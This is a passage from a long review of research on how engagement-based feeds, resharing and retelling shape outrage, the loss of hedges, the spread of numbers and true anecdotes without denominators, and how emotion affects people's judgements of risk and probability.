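Despite this feedback, Upworthy's headlines still contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, perhaps because the site presented itself as a source of good news, even though negative words won more clicks. Click rates also fell over the period, and Robertson and colleagues think readers may have got used to the style. In the copying model, such a loss of novelty would stop a rewarded style from taking over. Facebook also announced in 2016 that it would change its ranking to limit clickbait.

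In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software to identify expressions of moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later.

An outrageous news event could produce this pattern without any learning, because it would give people more reasons to express outrage and bring more likes when they did. The researchers therefore ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated service, where they controlled the feedback. Participants who received more approval for outrage expressed more of it. On Twitter, users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback, possibly because outrage was already a habit or a norm there.

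Politicians seem to learn in a similar way. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer et al., 2023) analysed 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to receive more likes and retweets, and the more they received, the more uncivil the politician's later tweets were. The study was observational, and American politics became more hostile in general over that decade, so feedback may not explain the whole rise.

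None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking, since outrage might earn extra likes in a chronological feed too. To show that ranking is responsible, researchers would have to measure how much ranking adds to the reward for an outraged post and whether posters respond to the increase.

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) makes a general case for studying posters. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" and argues that its main danger may be its effect on what people post. He thinks this explains how ranking can do serious damage even when experiments find mixed effects on people's opinions. His article is a commentary with no new data. The argument fits the evidence on outrage, but it is harder to refute because ranking could affect what people post even when experiments on users find nothing. It needs its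 own test, such as a comparison of what the same people post before and after a service changes its rewards.

### How much people see, and who chose it

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review the research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and question the scale of the problem. They conclude that most people see little false or extremist material, and that most of it is seen by a small minority who usually look for it. For example, websites that researchers considered untrustworthy received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. In the same period, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from such sites.

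They also criticise the use of engagement to measure what people see. In one American study, fake news sites received 7.0% of the clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Popular public posts can therefore exaggerate how much fake news an ordinary person reads. The same problem limits what Rathje and colleagues' study can show about people's feeds, but it does not affect the audits of Twitter and X, which recorded the posts selected for each participant.

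Much of the evidence on viewer demand comes from YouTube. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* describes an early audit that supported critics' claims that the site's recommendations led viewers down a "rabbit hole" towards extreme videos. It also describes evidence that YouTube steered people towards mainstream media after it changed its recommendations in 2019. Budak and colleagues cite a study from late 2020 in which 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels. Milli and colleagues point out that such viewers often reach these channels through subscriptions or links from other sites.

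An audit with bots can separate the effect of a viewer's choices from that of the recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had automated accounts watch the same videos as real people, so that YouTube would treat them alike. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real viewers had chosen. The difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan videos. When bots switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

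In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated accounts and found that YouTube recommended videos matching each account's politics. Recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed them, but a growing share came from channels that researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. That share never exceeded 2.5%, but more than a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

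Ranking amplified partisan posts on Twitter but moderated what people watched on YouTube. These results may differ because the two services rank by different signals, but the studies also made different comparisons. Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feed with a chronological one, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with the videos a person chose. A committed partisan's own choices may be more extreme than anything a recommender would offer, so the same recommender could look moderate compared with those choices and partisan compared with a chronological list.

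The disagreement with Budak and colleagues is also narrower than it looks, because they explicitly exclude divisive and alarmist content from their review, and the studies they cite mostly classify whole websites or channels as untrustworthy or extreme. A true report of a plane crash from a respected newspaper would not count as harmful exposure, however often it appeared. Their evidence is strong against the claim that ranking shows most people large amounts of false content, but it does not establish whether ranking shows them too many accurate reports of rare events. The research using YouTube bots also did not measure fear, anger or the accuracy of viewers' beliefs.

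Budak and colleagues mention one misjudged base rate, the share of news on social media that is misinformation. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see there is misinformation, far more than studies of exposure suggest, even allowing for different definitions. One possible reason is that news reports say false posts got "millions of views" without giving the total number of views on the platform. In the first quarter of 2023, Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the United States had 776 million views between them, which was 0.04% of all views there.

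## How uncertain claims, numbers and true anecdotes spread

An engagement-based feed can damage people's sense of probability only if information about the frequency of events and the strength of evidence is lost before it reaches them. Sharing can cause this loss in two ways.

Resharing copies a post word for word, hedges included, so any loss of hedging comes from which posts people choose to reshare. When people retell a claim in their own words, in a comment, a video or a conversation, they can also drop the hedge.

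### Hedged findings and retweets

The largest study of that choice is Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*. They collected English-language tweets from November 2017 to January 2023 that contained phrases such as "study shows" or "new paper". Their main analysis covered 2,162,661 tweets by 888,352 users. A language model scored each tweet's certainty from 1 to 7, after being trained on about 2,200 scientific findings that people had rated for certainty.

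When a user's tweet was one standard deviation more uncertain than that user's average, it received about 4% fewer retweets. Users who were one standard deviation more uncertain than other users received about 10% fewer. The 4% figure is the better estimate of the effect of hedging, because cautious users may differ from confident ones in ways the researchers could not measure.

In this sample, hedging was more strongly associated with retweets than emotional language was. For the same user, a one-standard-deviation increase in moral and emotional words was associated with 1.6% more retweets, and the same increase in negative words with only 0.3% more. The model's scores were also rough. Their correlation with people's ratings was only 0.42 on 100 tweets with very high or very low scores. Random errors of this kind usually make an association look weaker than it is.

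Even so, 4% is a small difference. Suppose hedged and confident tweets are equally common and one standard deviation apart. For every 100 retweets of confident tweets, hedged ones get 96, which is 49% of the total instead of 50%. If posters learned from this difference, as in the copying model, the hedged share of tweets would fall from 50% to 40% in ten rounds. But most tweets in the sample received no retweets, so few posters could have noticed the difference.

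Tentative findings may also be less interesting than firm ones, however people word them. To test the effect of wording alone, Stavrova and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten messages in two versions, one worded with certainty and one with uncertainty, and showed 292 people one version of each. Participants were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share the uncertain versions. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a message worded with certainty would be higher than one of a message worded with uncertainty about 56% of the time.

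The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a single hedge. In one original message, a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. In the certain version, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" this effect, and in the uncertain version it "suggests" that the probiotic "might potentially" have it. Participants therefore chose between an overclaim and a heavily hedged sentence, while ordinary scientific wording lies between the two. They also only reported what they would share and did not actually share anything.

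The uncertain wording lowered trust more than it lowered sharing, by 0.39 standard deviations. Readers should trust a tentative finding less, so the hedges helped the people who saw them. A feed with fewer hedges could leave readers more confident than the evidence justifies, though the experiment did not test this.

Stavrova and colleagues cite evidence that hedging terms have also become rarer in academic papers over the past two decades, while promotional words such as "groundbreaking" have become more common. In experiments they cite, verbal hedges reduced trust slightly, but numerical ranges mostly did not. Scientists might therefore lose less trust if they express uncertainty in numbers, provided that people are willing to share numbers.

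### Numerals travel, and doubt draws replies

People seem willing to share numbers about climate change. In *Numeric social-media posts engage people with climate science*, Peters, Markowitz and colleagues (2024) analysed about 8 million tweets by 1,598 climate scientists. Tweets with at least one numeral, such as "3" but not "three", received 16.9% more retweets than those without. They also received 5.2% fewer likes, but this result is fragile, because they received more likes in the simpler analysis that the researchers had registered in advance. On a Reddit forum about climate change, posts with numerals earned about 32% more upvotes, while comments with numerals showed no clear advantage.

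Any numeral counted, including a year, so Peters and colleagues controlled what the numbers described in an experiment. They showed 212 people tweets that gave the same consequence of climate change as a figure ("58.4%"), as a rough quantity ("more than half") or without any quantity ("much of"). A fourth version contained only an irrelevant number, such as a year. 20.5% of participants were at least somewhat likely to share the tweets with relevant figures, compared with 17–18% for the other versions. Participants also trusted these tweets more and thought an expert was more likely to have written them.

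This counts against the idea that sharing strips out quantitative information in general. But a claim can include a number without giving a rate. "1,500 people died within two weeks of vaccination" has no denominator, yet it might benefit from the same appearance of expertise. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have taken the numbers as a sign of trustworthiness without thinking about them, and that people could use numbers to spread misinformation.

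Two studies by the independent researcher Mohamed Soufan looked at replies as well as reposts. *Linguistic Uncertainty and Engagement in Arabic-Language X (formerly Twitter) Discourse* (Soufan, 2026) examined 16,695 Arabic posts about Lebanon from a 35-day period. *Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X* (Soufan, 2026) examined 2,258 English posts about American interest rates, inflation and elections from three days in April 2026. Soufan used a list of words and rules to label each post as uncertain or certain.

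| Study | Comparison | Retweets or reposts | Replies | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stavrova and colleagues | One standard deviation more uncertain, same user | −4% | not measured | not measured |
| Peters and colleagues | Numeral or none | +16.9% | not measured | −5.2% |
| Soufan, Arabic posts | Uncertain or certain | +65.2% | +81.5% | +47.0% |
| Soufan, English posts | Uncertain or certain | +13.4% | +82.0% | +3.4% |

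The figures from Soufan's studies are raw averages. After he adjusted the English data for topic, length and links, uncertain posts had only about 13% more replies. The pattern also varied by topic. Among posts on inflation, uncertain ones had 62% more reposts and 22% more replies, although Soufan writes that the gap was widest for replies in all three topics.

These studies suggest that precise figures spread, that people reshare caveats less, and that openly expressed doubt prompts argument. Experimental evidence supports the point about figures, but only for climate change. The point about caveats fits the tweets about research but conflicts with the Arabic posts, of which the uncertain ones received far more retweets.

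One explanation is that the studies measured different things. Soufan's list of uncertain language included questions and rumours, with phrases such as "it is said" and "sources". An unconfirmed report may be the most exciting news available during a political crisis, but a phrase like "this small trial suggests" rarely introduces exciting news. The list was also inaccurate. A native speaker agreed with fewer than half of the "uncertain" labels in a sample of the Arabic posts, and Soufan did not check the English labels this way. He also compared posts from different accounts without adjusting for follower counts, so news accounts with large audiences could explain part of the result.

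It is less clear whether doubt invites argument, because Soufan counted replies without analysing their content. People may have been answering questions politely. Both studies are observational, and their samples are small compared with the millions of tweets in the other studies. An experiment could settle this by posting the same claim with a hedge, as a question and as a rumour, and comparing the replies and reposts.

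If the pattern holds, how ranking affects uncertain posts depends on which behaviour it rewards. A feed that rewards reshares would slightly favour confident claims about research. One that weights replies heavily, as X's does, could favour questions and rumours.

### What disappears when people retell a claim

The "4% rule" for retirement savings began as a finding in a 1994 paper. Its author cautioned that his data were not typical and that generalising from them would be risky, and he was later surprised by how quickly others dropped these warnings. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) tell this story in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* to introduce experiments on how such warnings get lost.

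Researchers recorded forecasts about house prices in an unnamed American city and the revenue of an unnamed retailer. Each forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and the speaker sounded either reliable or unreliable. A reliable speaker might cite good sources and express high confidence, while an unreliable one might hesitate and admit they had no relevant credentials. In the main experiment, 540 people listened to the forecasts and retold them in voice messages. They could earn a bonus if their message changed listeners' beliefs as much as the original did. Another 1,510 people then heard either an original or a retelling, and reported what they thought the speaker had predicted and how reliable the prediction was.

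About 90% of the retellings mentioned the direction of the forecast, but only 30–45% gave any sign of its reliability. When listeners heard a retelling instead of the original, changing the forecast from a fall to a rise shifted their beliefs about the prediction 35.5% less, and changing the speaker from unreliable to reliable shifted their beliefs about reliability 90.1% less. A 2026 version of the paper, *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2026), reports that across several payment schemes, retelling weakened information about reliability "more than twice as much" as it weakened the claim.

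Retelling made reliable forecasts seem less reliable and unreliable ones seem more reliable, until the two were hard to tell apart. It did not make people more trusting overall. People who heard the originals changed their own expectations about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while those who heard retellings changed theirs by almost the same amount after either.

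Listeners weighed the evidence sensibly when they could tell how good it was. After a retelling, they gave weak and strong evidence nearly equal weight because they lacked information about its quality. Their estimates could therefore be wrong even though their reasoning was no weaker.

Graeber and colleagues measured a single retelling. In their main experiment, 64.5% of listeners' sensitivity to the content survived it. By extrapolation, if three people retold a forecast in turn and each lost the same proportion of what they heard, 27% would survive (0.645 × 0.645 × 0.645). The table also covers a version of the experiment in which the speaker stated the forecast and their confidence as numbers, and one that rewarded retellers directly for conveying the original's content.

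| Version of the experiment | Content left after one retelling | Reliability left after one | Content left after three (extrapolated) | Reliability left after three (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 64.5% | 9.9% | 27% | 0.1% |
| With numbers | 87.2% | 11.2% | 66% | 0.1% |
| Bonus for conveying content | 66.5% | 30.4% | 29% | 3% |

Using numbers seemed to preserve the forecast but not information about its reliability, even when the speaker said "I am only 10% confident". But the 87.2% is an imprecise estimate, and the true figure could be well below 70%.

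The extrapolated figures may be too pessimistic because people often hear the same claim more than once. *It happened to a friend of a friend* models rumours that people attribute to a credible friend of a friend. The attribution doesn't spread if each person hears the rumour from only one other person, but it can persist if everyone hears it from three. Similarly, if a third of retellings mention a forecast's reliability, someone who hears three independent retellings has a 70% chance of hearing at least one mention. But in Graeber and colleagues' experiment, even the retellings that mentioned reliability left out many of the original cues about it. As a result, between half and 70% of the extra loss of information about reliability remained when they considered only those retellings.

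The retellers remembered how reliable the forecasts were. When asked afterwards, they described the reliability as accurately as people who had just heard the original. They also considered it about as important to pass on as the prediction, but it didn't come to mind while they were speaking. When the recording screen reminded people to convey both, the reliability information survived as well as the prediction did.

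In a large collection of everyday British conversations, people who asked for information almost never asked how reliable it was. None of this evidence involves a feed, so people would drop hedges in conversation even if every platform showed posts in chronological order. A feed could make this loss of hedges worse if it favoured retellings over original sources, but these experiments do not show that it does.

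### Risk messages passed along a chain

A warning can stay alarming as people pass it on, even when its details are lost. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier studied this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) with triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. The first person in each of 15 chains read media articles about the chemical's benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person, who talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people.

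In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second repeated 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Messages from different chains also grew less alike. On average, the first messages of any two chains differed in 53% of their content, and the final messages differed in 87%.

Positive statements about triclosan disappeared faster than negative ones, so the messages became more negative as they travelled. Most participants passed on the harms more readily than the benefits, but some did the reverse. People who were more worried about triclosan tended to make the message more negative, though the correlation was modest (0.25).

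The messages in turn affected how people felt about the risk. Moussaïd and colleagues describe the effect with a simple rule, in which concern runs from 0 to 1 and the slant of a message is the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative:

new concern = old concern + 0.45 × (slant of the message − old concern)

Someone with a concern of 0.5 who hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.3, or about 0.64. If she then slants the message toward her new opinion when she retells it, the next person hears her opinion along with the remaining facts. In simulations based on this rule, groups usually became more extreme in the direction they already leaned. A chain of people who trust triclosan could therefore play down its risks.

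In the chains, facts disappeared fastest in the first two steps. After that, each remaining fact had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. If forecasts behave similarly, the three-retelling extrapolation would overstate how much disappears, because it applies the loss from the first retelling three times.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, compared a dreaded risk, nuclear energy, with a more ordinary one, food additives. In 14 chains of eight people, messages passed from person to person, starting from articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Averaged over the chains, 74% of the positive and negative statements in messages about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Only the messages about nuclear energy became clearly more negative along the chain.

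Each chain split in two at the sixth position. In one branch the sixth person read only the previous message, and in the other they also read the original balanced articles. Participants who read the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who didn't. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still much more negative than those at the start, and not clearly less negative than those in the other branch. With only seven chains on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The results still suggest that people can report individual facts correctly while giving a slanted selection of them.

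Fear and stress may not always strengthen this process. A later experiment with triclosan was published under the title *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*.

Resharing a post with a button also differs from retelling it, because it requires no memory and does not alter the message. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) had 1,080 people retell short stories in chains of three and, in another experiment, asked 1,200 people whether they would share the same stories online. Stories with a negative detail survived retelling better than neutral versions, and people were more willing to share them. Stories with a threatening detail also survived retelling better, but people were not clearly more willing to share them. Acerbi suggests that online sharing may favour such content less than retelling does. The chain experiments are therefore better evidence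 about conversations, comments and videos than about reshared posts.

### A true story without its denominator

A post can also mislead when every word is true. Budak and colleagues' review found that most people see little false content, but it left open the effect of accurate reports of rare events. The best measurements come from a 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who estimated how links about Covid-19 vaccines affected Facebook users in the United States.

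*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) treats a link's total effect as depending on how many people see it and how much it changes their minds. To measure persuasion, the researchers ran experiments with 18,725 participants in all, showing people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asking whether they intended to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The researchers then used machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated from January to March 2021, and weighted each prediction by the link's views.

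Fact-checkers had flagged some of the vaccine stories linked on Facebook as misinformation. *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that links to flagged stories had 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. The researchers estimated that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged links that encouraged doubts about vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

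A rough calculation shows why the flagged links had so little effect. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so 8.7 million views is 0.037 views per user, or one for every 27 users. In the experiments, seeing false claims lowered intentions by about 1.5 points. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 points, close to the researchers' estimate. The unflagged links were less persuasive than the flagged ones but reached far more people, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where Allen and Rand worked.

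More than 50 million people, over a fifth of Facebook's American users, saw a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that health officials were investigating. The story had more than six times as many views as all the links flagged as misinformation combined.

The headline leaves out how many people had been vaccinated and how many of them would have died anyway. Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine that has no effect on their health, and 0.4% of people like them die in an ordinary year. About 40,000 of them would die over the year, so about 1,500 would die within two weeks of their injection even though the vaccine harmed nobody. If the group were healthier, with a yearly death rate of 0.1%, about 380 would still die in those two weeks.

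Now suppose that the vaccine kills one person in 100,000. It would cause 100 extra deaths among the 10 million, for a total of about 1,600. Newspapers could find a sad case to report whether there were 1,500 deaths or 1,600, so one case hardly helps a reader tell a harmless vaccine from a dangerous one. Comparing the total with the expected number might help. If a death has an unusual cause, the relevant comparison is how often that cause kills unvaccinated people. Investigating a single death can therefore be sensible even when it is weak evidence about the overall risk.

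Fact-checkers would find nothing false in such a story. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen on a similar case, the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 American election. The story reported that military ballots found in the trash were mostly votes for Donald Trump. The claim was true, but the headline did not mention that only nine ballots were found, seven of them for Trump.

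A fall of 2.28 points across 233 million users would mean about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated. Allen's rough estimate is that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical stories. Both figures depend on the assumption that a headline affects someone scrolling through Facebook as it affects someone taking a survey. If repeated headlines have less and less effect, adding up the views would exaggerate the total. But the data covered only links, so the estimate leaves out videos, photos and text posts on Facebook itself. VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes it as a lower bound for that reason.

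The study measured intentions and did not ask people how common they thought deaths from the vaccine were. Readers may have overestimated the risk, or they may have judged it correctly and become more cautious. The results are indirect evidence that readers misjudged the risk, and they do not show whether anyone's reasoning became weaker.

The researchers also did not trace the views to Facebook's ranking. A story can reach 50 million people because the feed ranks it highly, many pages post it, or friends share it. In 2020, Facebook had already stopped boosting health posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains, so that feature may not explain the story's reach. To measure the role of ranking, researchers would need to know how many of the same users would have seen the story in a chronological feed.

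### Sceptics who were good with data

Research on opponents of mask rules during the pandemic counts against the idea that such headlines work because people are bad with numbers, at least for some committed sceptics. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Viral Visualizations*, analysed how charts about Covid-19 spread on Twitter and observed discussions in Facebook groups that opposed masks. Members of these groups made charts from official data and, like the experts they distrusted, argued that policy should follow the data. Supporters and opponents of masks drew very different conclusions from similar figures, which the researchers attribute to a deeper conflict over the place of science in public life.

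We can't infer how skilled the average Facebook user is from these groups, and people who make competent charts may still choose the figures that suit them. But giving the groups a missing denominator would probably not have changed many minds, because their members already used the official figures and disputed how officials had produced them.

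## Laboratory experiments on emotion and probability judgement

The Facebook vaccine study did not show whether readers of sceptical headlines misjudged the risk. In a laboratory, researchers can control what people know about a risk and change only how it makes them feel. These experiments are less realistic, however, because most participants only imagine the outcomes and most experiments last a single session.

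### Judging risk by feeling

Psychologists use "affect" to mean a feeling that something is good or bad. People who rely on the affect heuristic replace a hard question, such as how dangerous nuclear power is, with the easier question of how they feel about it. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviews evidence that emotional reactions to risks often differ from reasoned assessments of them.

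The heuristic would explain why people tend to think that risky technologies have few benefits, although a useful technology can be dangerous or safe. In 2000, the psychologist Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,552 American and British adults, who rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each. Reading about high benefits lowered people's estimates of the risk, and reading about high risks lowered their estimates of the benefits, but reading about low benefits did not change their estimates of the risk.

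Efendic and colleagues point out that this result does not prove that feelings are the cause. A reader might calmly reason that society would not rely so heavily on a technology unless it were fairly safe.

*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes two results that are hard to explain by calm reasoning. In one study, people offered to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, including terrorism. In another, people became more worried about a very small risk after discussing it, even when most of the discussion was reassuring. If posts have the same effect, a post debunking a scare could also spread the worry.

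### A 1% chance and a 99% chance

In the best-known experiment on emotion and probability, reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), participants said how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock. According to Sunstein and Zeckhauser, the median payment was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. Other participants faced a possible $20 penalty instead of a shock, and they would pay 18 times as much at 99% as at 1%.

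The median participant offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern when they asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Among the Harvard students, raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 increased the average payment from $59 to $241 with the plain description, but only from $211 to $250 with the vivid one.

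| Experiment | Increase in probability | Increase in payment, less emotional version | Increase in payment, more emotional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or shock (Rottenstreich and Hsee) | 99 times | 18 times | 1.4 times |
| Plain or vivid cancer (Sunstein and Zeckhauser) | 10 times | 4.1 times | 1.2 times |

The cancer experiment was small, with as few as 13 students in a group. Sunstein and Zeckhauser also cite a larger contrast from an earlier study that compared nuclear waste, which outrages people, with radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Outrage affected people's responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

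These participants were all given the probability, so missing information cannot explain their answers. The results are therefore closer to a weaker ability to weigh evidence than to a wrong estimate of a fact. But the amount someone offers to pay doesn't directly measure how they judge the probability. Someone who offers $7 may know that 1% is a small chance and may be paying to avoid an hour of dread before the experiment. That dread could be nearly as unpleasant at 1% as at 99%.

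### Replications and rival explanations

Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments has failed to replicate. In the original, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% when they were certain to get it. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. FORRT's entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, in its database of replications, lists no other attempt. Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, so their results neither confirm nor overturn it.

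*A shocking experiment* (2007) later used real electric shocks. Participants chose between lotteries in which the possible losses were shocks, and they distorted the probabilities about as much as people in earlier studies who chose between monetary losses. Imagined shocks may therefore exaggerate how far emotion makes people ignore probability.

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offer an explanation that does not depend on emotion. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but not a shock, because a shock has no number attached. This alone might explain why the amount people pay to avoid a shock depends only weakly on its probability.

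In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) tested this with 82 students in Basel. The students first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, then chose between pairs of medicines and between matching pairs of monetary losses. For example, a student might value avoiding fever at 15 francs and avoiding diarrhoea at 20. A 15% chance of fever then has an expected cost of 2.25 francs, and a 10% chance of diarrhoea has an expected cost of 2 francs. A student who weighs each outcome by its probability would choose the medicine that risks diarrhoea. A student who looks only at the worst outcome would choose the one that risks fever, because fever is less unpleasant.

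Students made the same choice in the medical and monetary versions only 55% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each student's choices better fitted a rule that weighs outcomes by probability or one that ignores probability. For monetary losses, 95% of students fitted the first rule and none fitted the second. For side effects, only 29% fitted the first, while 31% seemed to ignore probability. Neither rule described the other 40% better than guessing.

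Those figures come from students who saw only the names of the side effects. Others also saw their own price for each side effect, which gave them a number to multiply by its probability. This made no clear difference, as 22.5% of them still seemed to ignore probability. The result counts against the explanation that people ignore probability only because they lack a number to multiply.

Suter and colleagues also found that people responded less to probability when a monetary loss was more upsetting. But the more upsetting losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs compared with 15, so their size could explain the difference. An earlier study by the same group had classed 76% of participants as ignoring probability when they chose between medicines. The lower figure of 31% came from a stricter test, which allowed for people who use probabilities but distort them. Emotional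 outcomes therefore seem to make some people ignore probability in some choices.

### What people remember a day later

People usually judge a risk from what they remember of the posts they have read, and examples are easier to remember than figures. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs fades by 73% over a day, while the effect of a story fades by 32%.

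In the main experiment of an earlier version of the paper (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022), 985 people considered three imaginary products, each with a number of positive and negative reviews. Participants knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely. They then saw a statistic about one product, a story about another, and nothing about the third. A statistic might be that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. A story gave one randomly chosen review and several sentences about the experience behind it, such as Justin's visit to a restaurant where the sushi fell apart and the waiter was rude.

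Participants estimated the chance that a random review of each product was positive, both at once and a day later, and could win $30 for an accurate answer. For a product with many reviews, the best estimate from the numbers alone is:

estimated share of positive reviews = (positive reviews seen + 1) / (reviews seen + 2)

Four positive reviews out of 13 give an estimate of 5/15, or 33%. A single negative review gives 1/3, also 33%. Both should lower the estimate from 50% by the same amount, although someone who has seen 13 reviews should be more confident in it.

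| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Change in estimate at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Change remaining after a day | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| People who recalled the type of information and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

No participant saw both a story and a statistic about the same product. If the effects simply add up, someone who saw a conflicting story and statistic would at first lean towards the statistic by about 2 points. By the next day, without learning anything new, they would lean towards the story by almost 7 points.

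Graeber and colleagues argue that the gap arises mainly because similar memories of other products interfere when people try to recall what they learned about one. People easily confuse "four of 13" with other figures, but hardly anything else they read is similar to the story about Justin's sushi. In support of this, the gap grew when participants had to consider six products instead of three. The effect of statistics also faded less when participants imagined a typical review as they read the figures, though this didn't change their first estimates. The published version adds that people recall a story better when its content resembles the question that prompts them.

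Emotion seems to play a smaller part in this gap. Participants recalled 61% of stories whose details all matched the verdict, 55% of those with mixed details and 49% of those with neutral details. They recalled even the neutral stories much more often than the statistics. People who remembered the information correctly showed almost no gap, so the problem was recalling the evidence, not weighing it.

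A feed shows far more than six items in an evening, so interference could be stronger there, but the same would be true of a chronological feed. Ranking would make it worse only by showing more stories, or fewer statistics, than people would otherwise see.

### False stories after a correction

Stories can also keep affecting people who know they should ignore them. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had a good opinion of each of several imaginary companies. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph of praise or criticism. They knew there was a 50% chance the verdict was about a different company. They then learned whether it was, and gave a final estimate.

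If the verdict was about another company, it was irrelevant, and participants should have returned their estimate to 50%. The table shows how far their final estimates remained from 50% in the direction of the verdict.

| Version | Verdict alone | Verdict with story |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, text and video | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Main experiment, text only | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Participants confirmed that they had read the correction | −0.1 | 4.3 |
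| Participants knew beforehand that the verdict was irrelevant | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Neutral stories, text only | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The researchers call the verdict alone a "statistic", but it is a single opinion, such as that the company is good. The experiment therefore compares a bare claim with a more detailed one, and doesn't show how people respond to a false percentage after a correction. The information was false about the company in question but true of another, much like a genuine photograph with the wrong caption.

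Musolff and colleagues suggest that a vivid account shifts a person's starting point by bringing similar companies to mind, and that when the correction arrives, the person discards the verdict without noticing the shift. Participants did report more vivid mental images after irrelevant stories. When they described the company aloud, their tone of voice matched the story's slant more closely than it matched a bare verdict. Some people who said they had not used the story still leaned towards it by about one point.

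The neutral stories described a company's offices, products and customers without praising or criticising them. They had no detectable effect beyond the verdict alone, which fits the idea that emotional slant matters. But although the estimated difference was 0.9 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 2.4, and 2.4 was the difference for ordinary stories in text. A rough calculation from the margins of error suggests that chance could also explain the gap between the neutral and ordinary stories. The neutral stories may therefore have had a weaker effect rather than none.

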